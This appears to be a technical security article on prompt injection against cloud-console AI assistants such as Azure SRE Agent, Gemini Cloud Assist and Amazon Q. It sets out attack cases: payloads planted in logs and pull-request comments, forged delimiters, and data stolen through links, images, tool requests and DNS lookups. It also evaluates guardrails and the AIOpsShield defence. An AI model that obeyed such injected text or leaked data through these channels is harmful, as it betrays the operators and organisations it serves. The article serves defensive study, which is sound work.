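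Direct and indirect injection differ in much the same way. The comparison isn't exact, because a database always runs a trigger, while a model may ignore injected instructions. But an attacker needs an account to create a trigger and can write to a web server's log without one.

### How far each design reaches

An assistant's reach is the set of actions it can carry out, including reading data. In both designs, it depends on an account's permissions, *P*, and on the actions that the assistant's tools can perform, *T*:

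$$R_{\text{delegated}} = P_{\text{operator}} \cap T$$

$$R_{\text{own}} = P_{\text{assistant}} \cap T$$

A delegated assistant can take only those actions that both the user's permissions and its own tools allow. An administrator may have permission to delete a database, but an assistant without a tool for deleting can't do it. Some tools are so general that they exclude very little. Microsoft states that customers can extend Azure SRE Agent to automate any operation that they perform through Azure's command line. For an agent set up this way, the account's permissions are almost the only limit.

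A person who controls what the assistant does gains whatever is within its reach and beyond their own:

$$\text{gain of person } x = R \setminus P_x$$

The backslash removes everything that *x* could already do. With a delegated identity, the operator gains nothing, because the reach contains only actions the operator may already perform. A stranger with no account has an empty *P*, so the stranger gains the assistant's entire reach. The gain is the most an attacker could achieve, since the model may refuse or the operator may decline to confirm a change.

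Delegating the user's permissions to the assistant limits what a dishonest employee can do with it, but protects much less against an outsider whose text reaches an administrator's session. If text in a log entry leads the assistant to request the deletion of a database, the request arrives under the administrator's account like any other, so the platform can verify that the administrator is allowed to delete the database but not that they wanted to.

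### A worked example

Suppose an online shop runs on two web servers and keeps its backups in a storage bucket. The assistant's tools can search logs, read settings and files, open network ports, and delete files. A support engineer is allowed to read the logs and settings but not change anything, while an administrator is allowed to do everything. A stranger has put a payload in one web server's log by sending the server a request, the method Tenable's researchers used against Gemini.

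| Who uses which assistant | What a typed request could achieve | What a poisoned log could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer, with a delegated assistant | Reading logs and settings that the engineer can already read | A false report, a search of those same records, or a harmful fix that the engineer passes on |
| The administrator, with a delegated assistant | Any change the tools support, all of which the administrator could make by hand | The same changes, and a search of the backups |
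| The engineer, with an agent whose own account has write access | Opening a port or deleting the backups, which the engineer may not do alone | The same changes, possibly while nobody is signed in |

The table assumes that the model complies and that nothing else intervenes, such as a request for confirmation.

The engineer's delegated assistant is the safest of the three. If the payload makes the model try to delete the backups, the platform refuses because the engineer's account lacks the permission. The false report is still dangerous because the engineer may forward the suggested fix to the administrator, who has less reason to suspect that a stranger wrote it when it comes from a colleague.

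In the administrator's case, the poisoned log is the serious risk, because the stranger could not see the bucket before. A link that fills in a prompt would have the same reach if the assistant accepted the link and the administrator submitted the prompt. Afterwards, the platform's records would probably attribute the change to the administrator's account, which could mislead investigators.

The third case is closest to Hardy's compiler. The engineer needs no clever payload and may only have to ask for the port to be opened, unless the software checks the engineer's own permissions before the agent uses its account. But a separate account can also be safer. If it can only read logs, the agent can't delete the backups even when an administrator is using the agent, whereas a delegated assistant would have the administrator's full permissions. The risk depends largely on how limited the account's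 permissions are, so vendors and customers often treat least privilege, the practice of granting only the permissions a task needs, as a remedy.

### Assistants that borrow the operator's permissions

| Product | Whose permissions it uses | Who decides on a change |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Copilot | The operator's | The operator, who must confirm it |
| Azure's observability agent | Those of the person who started the chat or investigation | That person, who reviews the findings |
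| Gemini Cloud Assist | Generally the operator's | The operator, where the assistant supplies commands to copy |
| Amazon Q in the AWS console | Generally the operator's | The operator, who applies the fix |
| Azure SRE Agent | Its own, and sometimes an administrator's | An administrator, unless the agent runs autonomously |

Everyone in an organisation's Azure directory can use Azure Copilot by default, although the organisation's most senior administrators can restrict access. Microsoft says that Copilot can reach only the resources its user can reach and take only the actions its user may take. It also complies with resource locks, which prevent people from deleting or changing a resource until someone removes the lock, and with Privileged Identity Management, which lets people activate a powerful role for a limited time.

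The assistant's access can therefore change during the day. When an administrator activates a powerful role to deal with an outage, the assistant's access widens too. During an outage, the administrator is also most likely to ask the assistant to read error logs, which are the easiest records for strangers to write to.

Azure's observability agent uses the identity of whoever started the chat or investigation, according to Microsoft's *Governance, privacy, and AI model FAQ for Azure Copilot observability agent (preview)*. Customers can limit which resources it examines but can't exclude particular telemetry, such as a log field they distrust like the browser's user-agent string.

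Microsoft's answer to how it secures the model against malicious prompts is mostly that the agent works within existing access controls and can do only what its user already has permission to do. That limits the engineer in the example, but it does little against the stranger's log entry in the administrator's session, where the agent has the administrator's permissions.

Delegation may also fail to contain what the agent has read. When someone saves an investigation as an issue, the agent's summary, charts and suggested causes go into a shared workspace, where each colleague's role determines whether they can open the issue. A colleague who can open the issue but not all the underlying logs could read a summary of records they aren't allowed to see. A false report saved this way would also reach more people.

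It isn't entirely clear how the observability agent is authorised when it works unattended. Microsoft's FAQ describes autonomous use as a future possibility that "might use managed identities", which are accounts that Azure creates for programs and whose credentials it manages. But Sanfilippo describes the agent as able to run autonomously and continuously. The FAQ still describes the preview version, so the product may have changed since. If so, unattended runs could have different limits from those Microsoft gives for interactive ones.

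Gemini Cloud Assist and the console version of Amazon Q also generally use the operator's permissions, but this is harder to do for background work. When a Google Cloud alert starts an investigation, there may be no operator signed in, so the investigation needs either permission that someone granted in advance or its own account.

### Azure SRE Agent's own account

Azure SRE Agent combines the two designs. When a customer creates an agent, Azure creates a managed identity for it. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* explains that the customer chooses which resource groups (named collections of resources) the agent may work on and gives it one of two permission levels. The default level, Reader, is for diagnosis. The Privileged level also lets the agent change resources of the types it finds in those groups. It can then carry out approved actions directly, such as restarting a program or giving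 it more computing power.

A Reader agent can still change a few things. At both levels, the agent receives the Monitoring Contributor role, which lets it acknowledge and close alerts and update monitoring settings across the whole subscription, the larger unit that contains the resource groups. An agent that its owner thinks of as read-only would therefore have permission to follow an injected instruction to close an intrusion alert, though no published test has covered this. The customer can't remove the agent's permissions individually and can only withdraw its access to a whole resource group.

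The agent tries its own account first. If that account lacks a permission, the agent can ask to use a person's instead, which Microsoft calls acting on behalf of the user. Only someone with the SRE Agent Administrator role can agree to this. Once they have, the agent's reach is wider:

$$R = (P_{\text{agent}} \cup P_{\text{administrator}}) \cap T$$

The symbol ∪ means that the two sets of permissions are combined. The approval request also includes a scope, so the agent may not receive all of the administrator's permissions.

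Microsoft gives two accounts of how long the agent keeps an administrator's permissions. According to *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, the agent returns to its own account after the operation and does not retain the administrator's permissions. But according to *Agent Permissions*, Microsoft encrypts and stores the administrator's token, a digital pass that proves the permission, and during a deep investigation the agent reuses it for every operation in that task. On the second description, an administrator could grant access for a harmless step, and the agent could still have that access when it later reads a log containing an attacker's text.

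The agent's users have roles of their own, separate from their permissions on the servers. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* lists four:

- Readers can look at the agent's conversations, logs and incidents.
- Standard Users can also chat with the agent, run diagnostics and request actions.
- Authors can build custom versions of the agent and write response plans, but can't chat.
- Administrators can do all of this and approve actions.

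In Microsoft's example, an engineer with the Standard User role asks the agent to fix a configuration problem. The agent drafts a plan but can't carry it out until an Administrator approves. It then makes the change with its own account or with the Administrator's permissions. This is the third case of the worked example with an approval step added, which keeps the engineer from simply using the agent's permissions. Approval stops an attack from a poisoned log only if the Administrator recognises that the plan is harmful, and a planted fix can look like an ordinary repair.

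The check also depends on the run mode, which determines whether the agent asks for approval before it acts. Customers set the mode for each response plan and scheduled task, and Standard Users can create scheduled tasks. An organisation that relies on approvals would want to know whether its Standard Users can schedule tasks that run without them.

Standard Users can upload documents to the agent's knowledge base and connect it to code repositories, which gives an insider another route of attack. A dishonest engineer could upload a false runbook that recommends wider permissions for the engineer's own account whenever a certain fault occurs. If the agent later used the runbook while helping an Administrator, its proposal to widen those permissions would appear to follow the company's own procedures. This attack is inferred from what the roles allow, and researchers have not demonstrated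 it.

Readers can also view the agent's conversations, which may reveal a good deal. Microsoft recommends the Reader role for auditors and others who need visibility. If the agent quotes a setting or a command's output in its answer, a Reader can see it even without permission to run that command.

### What the working context holds

An agent's working context is the material available to it during a task, from the user's request to the results of its commands. This material can be sensitive. A flaw in Azure SRE Agent, CVE-2026-32173, let outsiders watch the agent's prompts, its commands and the credentials it handled.

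This was an authentication flaw, not prompt injection. The agent's software failed to establish correctly who somebody was, so outsiders could watch the agent without sending the model any text. Microsoft's official record, *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), lists the affected part as a SignalR hub. SignalR is Microsoft's software for sending live updates to web pages and other programs, and it can be used to show a user what an agent is doing as it works.

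Microsoft published the record on 2 April 2026 and gave the flaw 8.6 out of 10 for severity. An attacker needed no privileges and no action by the victim, but could read information without being able to change it. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation and noted that an attacker could automate the attack. Microsoft issued a CVE number even though it runs the whole service on its own servers.

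The flaw matters for prompt injection because an injected instruction enters the same working context. For example, a command can include a password or print a configuration file that contains one. The password is then in the model's input with the attacker's text. The attacker would still have to get the model to send the password somewhere, but would not have to break the authentication to reach it.

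### When the permission checks fail

A more severe flaw in the same product followed in August. According to Microsoft's one-sentence description of CVE-2026-62830, reproduced in Lutra Security's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), missing authorization in the agent let an "authorized attacker" gain additional privileges over a network. Authorization is the check on what a user may do after the system has identified them, so the attacker could already sign in with low privileges.

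The flaw scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity because an attacker could read data, alter it and disrupt services, with effects beyond the agent itself. Microsoft fixed it on 6 August, according to Arghire's *Microsoft, Apple Release Fresh Security Updates*. Zero Day Initiative's *The August 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) lists it as neither publicly known before the fix nor exploited. Microsoft considered exploitation less likely, according to Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for August 2026* (2026).

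Microsoft's description would fit a user with few privileges who gained use of the agent's more privileged account, but it is too general to establish that. It does point to a missing check in ordinary code rather than a misled model, so training the model to resist every known payload might not fix the flaw.

An attacker may also be able to steal the agent's identity. In March 2026, Microsoft fixed a flaw in Azure MCP Server, a related product that connects AI agents to Azure through the Model Context Protocol. Some of its tools expect the identifier of an Azure resource. *Microsoft Patches 84 Flaws in March Patch Tuesday, Including Two Public Zero-Days* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that someone who could talk to an agent connected to the server could supply their own web address instead. The server would send a request to that address and might include its managed identity token.

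With the token, the attacker could act as the server directly, without going through the agent. The limits of the agent's tools would no longer matter, because the attacker's reach would be everything that the account may do:

$$R_{\text{stolen token}} = P_{\text{assistant}}$$

If a vendor gives an account wide permissions and relies on a short list of tools to restrict the agent, anyone who obtains a leaked token for that account can bypass the restriction.

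### The Amazon Q plug-in incident of July 2025

The tampering with Amazon Q Developer that Shah cites took place in July 2025 and targeted the user's permissions. It affected the coding plug-in for Visual Studio Code, not the console assistant, but the danger to cloud resources was similar. Developers often keep credentials for their company's AWS account on the computer they code on, and an assistant that runs commands there can use those credentials much as a delegated console assistant uses an operator's permissions.

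According to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*, the attacker added the malicious change to the plug-in's source code on 13 July, when the plug-in had nearly one million installs. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the problem to an "inappropriately scoped" GitHub token in the system that builds the plug-in. The token's excessive permissions gave the attacker access before the plug-in could misuse anyone else's permissions.

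Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) describes a planted prompt meant to delete the developer's own files as well as cloud resources. AWS would probably have accepted the cloud commands if the developer's account had permission to run them.

The attack failed because of a mistake in the attacker's code. According to ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2025-8217*, the code ran when the plug-in started and was supposed to call Amazon Q's command-line tool, but a syntax error made the call fail. AWS replaced the affected version, 1.84.0, with 1.85.0 and told customers to remove the old one. The prompt never reached the model, so the incident doesn't show whether the model would have followed it.

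## How data leaves through links, images and tool calls

An injected instruction can make an assistant gather passwords, settings and lists of servers, but the assistant displays them on the operator's screen, where an outside attacker can't read them. To steal the data, the attacker also needs a way to exfiltrate it, meaning send it somewhere they can read it.

Most known methods put the stolen data in a web address. An address can carry extra text, which the server receives with every request. If the model writes an address on the attacker's site that includes a password, any request for that address sends the attacker the password, even if the page doesn't exist. Name lookups, which computers make before they connect to a site, can carry data in a similar way.

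| Channel | What the victim must do | What the attacker receives | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Get an answer based on the payload, then click | The text that the model put in the address | Removing addresses or showing them as plain text |
| Image | Display the answer | The same, as soon as the browser loads the image | Not displaying images, or loading them only from approved sites |
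| Tool that requests an outside address | Start a task in which the assistant reads the payload | The text that the model put in the request | Approved destinations only, or a person's consent to each request |
| Name lookup (DNS) | Start such a task, if the assistant can run commands or code | Short pieces of text inside the requested name | Consent to the command, or a filter on lookups |

With the last two channels, the operator may not even have to be present, since an alert can start an investigation in some products.

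### Links that the operator clicks

An early example involved Amazon Q for Business, a related workplace assistant. Embrace The Red's *AWS Fixes Data Exfiltration Attack Angle in Amazon Q for Business* describes a test with a file that contained an injected instruction. The assistant responded with a link labelled "Sign In", whose address included a summary of the user's messages. Clicking the link would have sent the summary to the researcher's site. He reported the problem on 4 December 2023, and by 29 December Amazon had deployed a worldwide fix that replaced addresses in answers with a note that the URL was not displayed.

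Tenable's asset-leak scenario for Gemini Cloud Assist would use a link in the same way, but to leak more valuable data. The instruction in the log would make Gemini write a link whose address contains a list of the organisation's public resources or permission mistakes. The operator would then have to click the link.

The researchers did not report doing this. They said only that it "should be possible" because Gemini had permission to query Google's inventory of resources. The permission would allow the query, but Gemini would also have to run it while answering a question about something else, then copy the results into an address.

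What can leak probably also depends on how the operator starts the request. According to Google Cloud's *Riassumere le voci di log con l'assistenza di Gemini*, the log summary feature sends Gemini only the text of the selected entry, so the answer can't draw on other resources in the project. If this was also true when Tenable ran its test, the "Explain this log entry" button could produce a phishing link but not an inventory of assets. Leaking that inventory would require a question in the chat panel, where the assistant can run its own searches. Tenable lists both ways of triggering the flaw but doesn't say which one the asset leak would use.

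The stolen data would vary in value. Outsiders can find many public resources by scanning the internet, but they can't easily see an organisation's permission settings, and a mistake there might give them a way in.

Google's fix stops log summaries from displaying working links. According to Tenable's advisory, the address now appears as plain text beside the words that used to be clickable. This prevents data from leaving through links in those summaries unless the operator copies the address into a browser. The fix doesn't affect what Gemini reads, which queries it can run, tool requests or name lookups. Tenable says the change covers only log summaries, so it may not apply to answers in the chat panel, where the asset leak would be more likely to work.

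Tenable found that Google's Gemini products already filtered external images and redirected links through a Google address. The phishing link still worked in Cloud Assist, so Google had apparently not applied the same protection to every feature.

### Images that the browser loads by itself

Many chat panels accept Markdown, a notation for formatting text, and turn it into headings, links and images. The browser fetches an image as soon as it displays the answer, so the victim doesn't have to click. SearchLeak used such an image request to take an email's subject line from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

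The closest case to an administrative console is GrafanaGhost, an attack that required the assistant to include an image from the attacker's server in its answer. Grafana blocks images from outside sites, but CyberScoop reports that Noma's researchers bypassed the check by writing the address in a form that the check accepted as safe and the browser treated as an outside server. Grafana Labs has fixed this flaw. Grafana Labs and Noma disagree about how hard it would be to make the assistant obey the attacker's instruction.

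An image can also leak data long after a filter has blocked the answer containing it. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes a test on the web console where developers review conversations from applications they built on OpenAI's models. The researchers built a mock banking application that checked customers' identities, and planted an injection in one of its six data sources. The model responded with an image whose address contained the customer's personal and financial details. A second model in the application flagged and blocked the answer, so the user never saw the image.

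A developer would likely open the logs to find out why the application had blocked an answer. When the researchers opened the conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, the viewer formatted the text, and the browser loaded the image and sent the data to their server. Displaying answers only as plain text in the application would not have prevented this, because that protection does not extend to the viewer. A vendor therefore has to control images on every page that displays the model's output, including the pages for investigating attacks.

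The company that handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI closed this report as "not applicable" in December 2025. OpenAI reopened it on 22 January 2026, after PromptArmor published its findings, and said a fix was under way.

The simplest control is not to display images from the model. Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* describes an image that sent the chat history from Google's Generative AI Studio, a tool for trying out models, to an attacker's server. Google appears to have fixed this by no longer rendering links and images. The post calls this "probably the best possible fix" for a product that doesn't need those features. A cloud console may need charts, but it can draw them from its own data without fetching anything from an address the model wrote.

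### Tools that send data out

An assistant that can fetch web pages can leak data by requesting an address that contains it, and controls on what the screen displays don't prevent this. Tenable demonstrated such a leak with the browsing tool of Google's general Gemini assistant. A plain instruction to send the user's saved information to an outside site failed because Gemini treated it as suspicious. But a feature that displayed Gemini's reasoning also revealed the format in which it called the tool. The researchers wrote a new prompt in that format, with a placeholder for the user's information. Gemini filled in the placeholder and requested the address, which sent the mock victim's data to the researchers' server. Google told Tenable that it now prevents such leaks when the instruction comes from an indirect injection.

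Limiting a tool to approved addresses makes it safer, but the limits can have gaps. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* praises the design of Claude's web-fetching tool for avoiding data leaks, then links to a 2026 account by Ayush Paul, who found a flaw in the design.

Data can also leave through a service that the organisation uses every day. Google Cloud's *Secure your app with VPC Service Controls* treats sending an email or creating a ticket as a potential path out. Google blocks these actions in Gemini Enterprise, a related product, when customers use VPC Service Controls to draw a boundary around their cloud projects to stop data leaving. A console assistant that replied to support tickets would carry the same risk. If an attacker filed the ticket and the assistant put private data in the reply, the ticket system would deliver it to the attacker.

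The attacker may be a customer of the same cloud provider. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Cloud Logging Cross-Tenant BigQuery Leak with Log Analytics* (2026) describes such a case, though it involved no AI. A crafted link to Google Cloud's own log-analysis page automatically ran a database query with the permissions of whoever opened it. The query read the victim's private data and was written to fail with an error message containing that data. Google Cloud then recorded the error in the attacker's logs. A network filter that allowed traffic to Google's addresses would probably have missed this because the data never went to an outside website.

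By 28 January 2026, Google had stopped running these queries automatically and added a warning for queries that combine resources with different owners. Nobody has published a test in which a console assistant makes the same kind of query, but an assistant that could write and run one would pose a similar risk. In its advice on injection through its tool servers, Google Cloud suggests access boundaries that restrict an agent to the organisation's own resources. If the agent uses a person's identity, the boundary also restricts what that person can access manually.

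### Data hidden in name lookups

A Domain Name System (DNS) lookup can travel through several servers until it reaches one that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore see lookups for names within it. If a program adds a secret to the front of such a name, the lookup delivers the secret to the attacker even if a firewall blocks the connection that would normally follow.

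Embrace The Red demonstrated this with the Amazon Q Developer plug-in for Visual Studio Code. The researcher put an instruction in a comment in a source file and asked the plug-in to explain the file. The plug-in then read a different file containing the developer's secrets and ran a network-testing command with the first line of that file in the host name. It did not ask for consent because the command was on its read-only list, but a command that changes nothing on the computer can still send data out.

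The model refused to contact addresses belonging to well-known security-testing services, but it contacted an ordinary domain that the researcher owned. A vendor that tested only with those services could wrongly conclude that the model prevented such leaks.

Version 1.24.0 of the plug-in's language server, released on 29 July 2025, requires a person to confirm these commands. AWS describes the flaw in milder terms than the researcher does. It says a developer had to accept a suggestion containing the command, and that the command could leak "metadata". In the researcher's demonstration, the developer only asked for an explanation, and a key leaked. AWS also says the commands could run without human confirmation, so it is unclear what it means by accepting the suggestion.

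A console assistant can leak data through this channel only if it has a tool for running commands or code. Vendors often run that code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, but the isolation can be incomplete. AWS had advertised the sandbox mode of its service for running code for customers' agents as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that the sandbox still allowed public DNS lookups, which the researchers used to extract test files from cloud storage. They split the data across many lookups because each part of a domain name can hold only 63 characters.

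BeyondTrust reported the problem in September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November, withdrew it, and decided in December to change the documentation instead, explaining that the sandbox needed DNS lookups to reach the storage service. AWS closed the channel on 15 April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings. Customers who need tighter control can run the code in their own private network and use a DNS firewall to block lookups of names they haven't approved.

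### What vendors document about these exits

According to AWS, AWS DevOps Agent, which investigates incidents, can send data out in updates to ticket systems and to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its built-in tools can't change resources, except to open tickets and support cases. The agent does not remove personal information from its summaries, so AWS recommends that customers remove it from their logs beforehand.

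Customers can also list web addresses for the agent to read and connect their own tools. AWS advises them to list only trusted sources, because the content could manipulate the agent, and to allow only read-only tools. AWS doesn't mention that a request to read an outside page can itself carry data out, as the read-only command did in the Amazon Q plug-in. It also doesn't explain in its security documentation how the agent's web interface handles links and images.

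Microsoft's *Control image rendering and embedded URLs* warns that attackers can use images and embedded URLs to steal data. Administrators can switch off both images and clickable links in Copilot Studio, but this doesn't establish how Azure Copilot displays its answers.

### What attackers can do without an exit

Closing all four channels would make data theft much harder but would do little to stop false reports, because a summary that describes an intrusion as harmless only has to reach the operator and needs no link or image. Plain text can also persuade the operator to send data out. In the laboratory runs by the Emerging Evaluations Project, the planted instruction was for analysts to email the attacker, which would work just as well without a clickable link.

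Harmful commands can do damage without sending data outside the organisation's systems, for example by deleting a backup or installing a vulnerable database. Some commands also let an attacker take data without involving the assistant again. If an operator follows an injected diagnosis and makes a private storage bucket public, the attacker can download its contents directly.

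## Defences on the way in: marking, filtering and rewriting untrusted text

Vendors also try to limit the effect of an attacker's text before the model answers. They can mark the text as untrusted, scan it with a guardrail, replace it with neutral labels, or train the model to ignore any instructions in it.

### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft's guidance on indirect injection, shows the model which parts of its input outsiders may have written. In one version, the software puts short marker texts, called delimiters, before and after the untrusted content, and the vendor instructs the model to treat everything between them as data. Other versions insert a special character between all the words or encode the whole passage, so that the marking runs throughout the text.

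An attacker who can guess the closing delimiter can put it in the payload, so that the rest of the payload appears to be outside the marked area. Tenable's researchers used the same trick by imitating the end of the User-Agent field. Developers can prevent this forgery by generating a new random delimiter for each request, but the model may still follow instructions inside the marks, because the marks are only more tokens in its input. In Pandey and Bhujang's laboratory test, forged structure succeeded in 75% of summaries even with marked fields.

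Marking also fails if the software doesn't apply it everywhere, as happened in Microsoft's Azure DevOps MCP server, a related product that lets AI agents read and operate Azure DevOps with the user's permissions. The security company Manifold read the server's source code in July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI* (2026). Manifold found that the tools for wiki pages and build logs passed their output through a shared function that added the delimiters. The tool that fetches a pull request didn't call that function, so the agent received the pull request's description unmarked.

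Anyone who opens a pull request can put HTML comments in its description. The web page doesn't display these comments, but the API returns them word for word, so the agent receives text that a human reviewer doesn't see on the page.

In Manifold's test, a contributor to one project opened a pull request with instructions in such a comment. When the reviewer asked an agent to examine the pull request, the agent started a pipeline (an automated series of build steps) in a different project and read a confidential wiki page that the contributor couldn't open. It then posted the page in a comment on the pull request, where the contributor could read it. The attack worked with Copilot CLI and Claude Code. The agent's actions looked authorised because it used the reviewer's permissions, as eSecurity Planet's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* points out.

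Marking wiki pages made no difference because the payload was in the pull request, while the wiki page contained the secret. The case doesn't show that marking the pull request too would have stopped the attack, because The Hacker News describes no comparison that tests this.

The attack also required the attacker to have write access to a project, the reviewer to have wider access than the attacker, and the agent to be free to use its tools without asking. If the agent had asked for approval before each action, the reviewer might have noticed a pipeline starting in an unrelated project. Microsoft called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk" and advised customers to review proposed changes before giving them to an AI tool, but this is little help when the review page hides the payload. Administrators can instead search open pull requests for HTML comments, and check the agent's records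 for pipelines, wiki pages or comments that don't belong in a code review.

The gap was still in the source code when The Hacker News checked it on 21 July 2026. The latest release, version 2.8.0 of 24 June, had not fixed it, the flaw had no CVE number, and Microsoft had not said whether it would change the code. In August Microsoft made a hosted version of the server generally available, but InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026) mentions neither the flaw nor a fix. Manifold tested only the local version. It says the cause is in the server's code, not in the way agents connect to it, so the hosted version may have the same gap. According to InfoQ, Microsoft has promised to keep the two versions' tools aligned, and Claude Code users must use the local version for now because they can't yet connect to the hosted one.

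A console assistant could develop the same kind of gap whenever its vendor adds a tool. Adding the marks in the code that passes every tool's result to the model would probably be safer. That code would then mark a new tool's output by default, and the tool's developer would have to deliberately exempt it.

### Guardrails that miss attacks in logs

Two research groups tested guardrails on logs, both with laboratory agents.

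Shah included four guardrails in the LogJack benchmark. The test software sent them whatever a model's reading tools returned and recorded their verdicts, but it always let the text through so that the same trials could measure the models' behaviour. Pasquini and colleagues tested three guardrails on the AIOpsDoom payloads. They separately scanned each line the system returned, including the output of operating-system commands.

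| Guardrail | Test | Attacks flagged | Reported false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock | LogJack | No score, because it doesn't inspect tool results | None |
| Azure Prompt Shield | LogJack | 1 of 32 | None |
| Google Model Armor | LogJack | 0 of 32 | None |
| ProtectAI's open-source classifier | LogJack | 1 of 32 | 1 of 10 benign controls |
| Azure Prompt Shields | AIOpsDoom | 0% | None |
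| Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 | AIOpsDoom | 0% | None |
| DataSentinel | AIOpsDoom | 15% | None |

The first row shows a gap in coverage rather than a failure to recognise attacks. The effect is much the same for a customer who relies on that guardrail to protect a log-reading agent, because a poisoned log reaches the model unscanned.

In LogJack, Azure's guardrail flagged only one of the 32 payloads, an entry marked "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". The sample is small, but the true detection rate for payloads like these is unlikely to be above about 16% for Azure's guardrail or 11% for Google's.

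According to Shah, all the guardrails detected the same payloads once the log formatting was removed. The paper's explanation is "contextual camouflage", in which timestamps, severity levels, service names and error traces make the payload look like ordinary operational text. This may well be partly right, but the paper gives no counts for the comparison. The detection claim is also surprising for the disguised payloads. One of them reports a denied permission, cites a procedure called SOP-2847, and gives a command that attaches broad permissions to a production role. It reads like a runbook with or without a timestamp, and a filter that flagged it would probably flag many real runbooks.

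Pasquini and colleagues attribute their result to the meaning of the payloads. An AIOpsDoom payload gives a false cause for a problem and a matching fix, whereas detectors look for attempts to make the model abandon its task. Because the researchers scanned each line separately, neighbouring lines could not have disguised the payload, but the formatting within its own line might have. Neither paper separates the effect of the payload's meaning from that of log formatting. Doing so would require testing direct commands and false fixes, each with and without log formatting.

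The absence of false alarms in the AIOpsDoom test sounds better than it is. Two of the guardrails flagged nothing at all, and a filter that never flags anything can't raise a false alarm. DataSentinel did better, with a recall of 15%:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{payloads flagged}}{\text{all payloads}}$$

DataSentinel is a detector, a language model that its developers trained against a simulated attacker who adapts to it. It still missed 85% of payloads from an attacker who had not adapted to it. A determined attacker would adapt, and Shah cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which adapted attacks got past all eight defences tested.

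Making a guardrail more sensitive is difficult for logs, where harmless lines can vastly outnumber poisoned ones. Suppose an assistant reads 100,000 log lines a day, ten of them poisoned, and the guardrail flags 90% of the poisoned lines and 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag nine poisoned lines and about 1,000 harmless ones. If the software deletes flagged lines, the assistant loses about 1,000 pieces of evidence, probably including many error messages with useful advice. If the operator has to check them instead, the operator will soon stop reading the warnings.

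Guardrails may also be good at stopping the attacks that models already resist. GPT-4o resisted every ordinary prompt injection in the AIOpsDoom comparison, even though Pasquini and colleagues had switched off its external safeguards, so a guardrail trained on such payloads would have added little. The false fixes that did mislead the agent passed through guardrails all or most of the time.

These results apply to guardrails that customers can buy or download. Neither paper tested the filters inside Azure Copilot or Gemini Cloud Assist, which may be different.

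### Replacing outsiders' text with labels

Pasquini and colleagues built a defence, AIOpsShield, that edits each record before the agent reads it. It replaces all text that it has identified as coming from outside users, including harmless text, because it doesn't try to recognise attacks.

This depends on three assumptions: developers can know in advance what kinds of record their application produces, software can split each record into its parts, and the agent seldom needs the outsider's exact words to diagnose a fault.

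Before anyone deploys the agent, the defender has to find the fields that outsiders can write to:

1. The defender runs AIOpsDoom's crawler on their own site and can add any addresses that it missed.
2. The fuzzer sends requests to those addresses with a unique harmless string, called a canary, in the fields that visitors control.
3. The software collects all the logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the canary, including versions with different capitals or a common encoding. Any field that contains it is one an attacker could use.
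4. For loosely structured records, a language model writes a regular expression, which is a pattern that matches the record and separates its variable parts. For strictly structured ones, such as JSON, ordinary code derives a template.
5. The language model gives each part a label, such as "username", and the software marks the parts that contained the canary as untrusted.

An outsider can't mislead the language model that writes these patterns, because the records it processes contain only the defender's test strings. A pattern could still fail on unusual characters, so Pasquini and colleagues gave the model five versions of each record with random strings in place of the canary. If the pattern did not match all five, the software returned an error message and the model tried again. They still recommend that a person check the patterns.

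Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares each record that the agent requests with the templates. When one matches, it replaces the untrusted parts and reassembles the record. The paper gives an example from SocialNet, in which the attacker put payloads in a failed sign-in:

| Part of the record | What the attacker or program wrote | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Time, program file and type of error | A sign-in failure at a certain time | The same text |
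| Username | "[SOLUTION]", then a false cause | User#12 |
| Address of the previous page | "#HINT", then the same false cause | Referrer_url#16 |

The same value always gets the same label, even in later investigations, so the agent can still see that one user failed to sign in 300 times, that all the errors followed visits to one page, or that they began just after an update. Error codes, times and the names of the affected programs also stay in the text. Operators can read the original text, because AIOpsShield changes only the copy that goes to the agent.

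The agent loses the content of the replaced values. If a site fails only in an old version of one browser, the agent will see errors linked to several USERAGENT labels, with nothing to show that they all stand for that browser. If a stray character in a product number crashes the shop, the agent will see a label where the character was.

### What AIOpsShield's tests measured

The set-up produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. Pasquini and colleagues then reran their main attacks, which had succeeded in 90% of trials without the defence. None succeeded this time, because AIOpsShield replaced every payload before it reached the agent.

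This is a much stronger result than any guardrail achieved, but the test favoured the defence. AIOpsShield looked for untrusted fields with the same crawler and fuzzer that the attack used to deliver its payloads, so the test could not reveal any route into the logs that both missed. The researchers argue that defenders have the advantage because they can read the application's source code and so find entry points at least as well as an outsider. That is true of a careful defender with enough time, but less so of a company that runs the automatic set-up once and never checks it.

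To test whether AIOpsShield impairs an agent when there is no attack, the researchers gave a Flash agent with GPT-4.1 twelve tasks from AIOpsLab, three times each. It completed 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it. The researchers correctly call the difference statistically insignificant, but a sample this small can't rule out a drop of 20 percentage points. The agent also failed five of the twelve tasks every time in both conditions, so those tasks could not have shown any loss.

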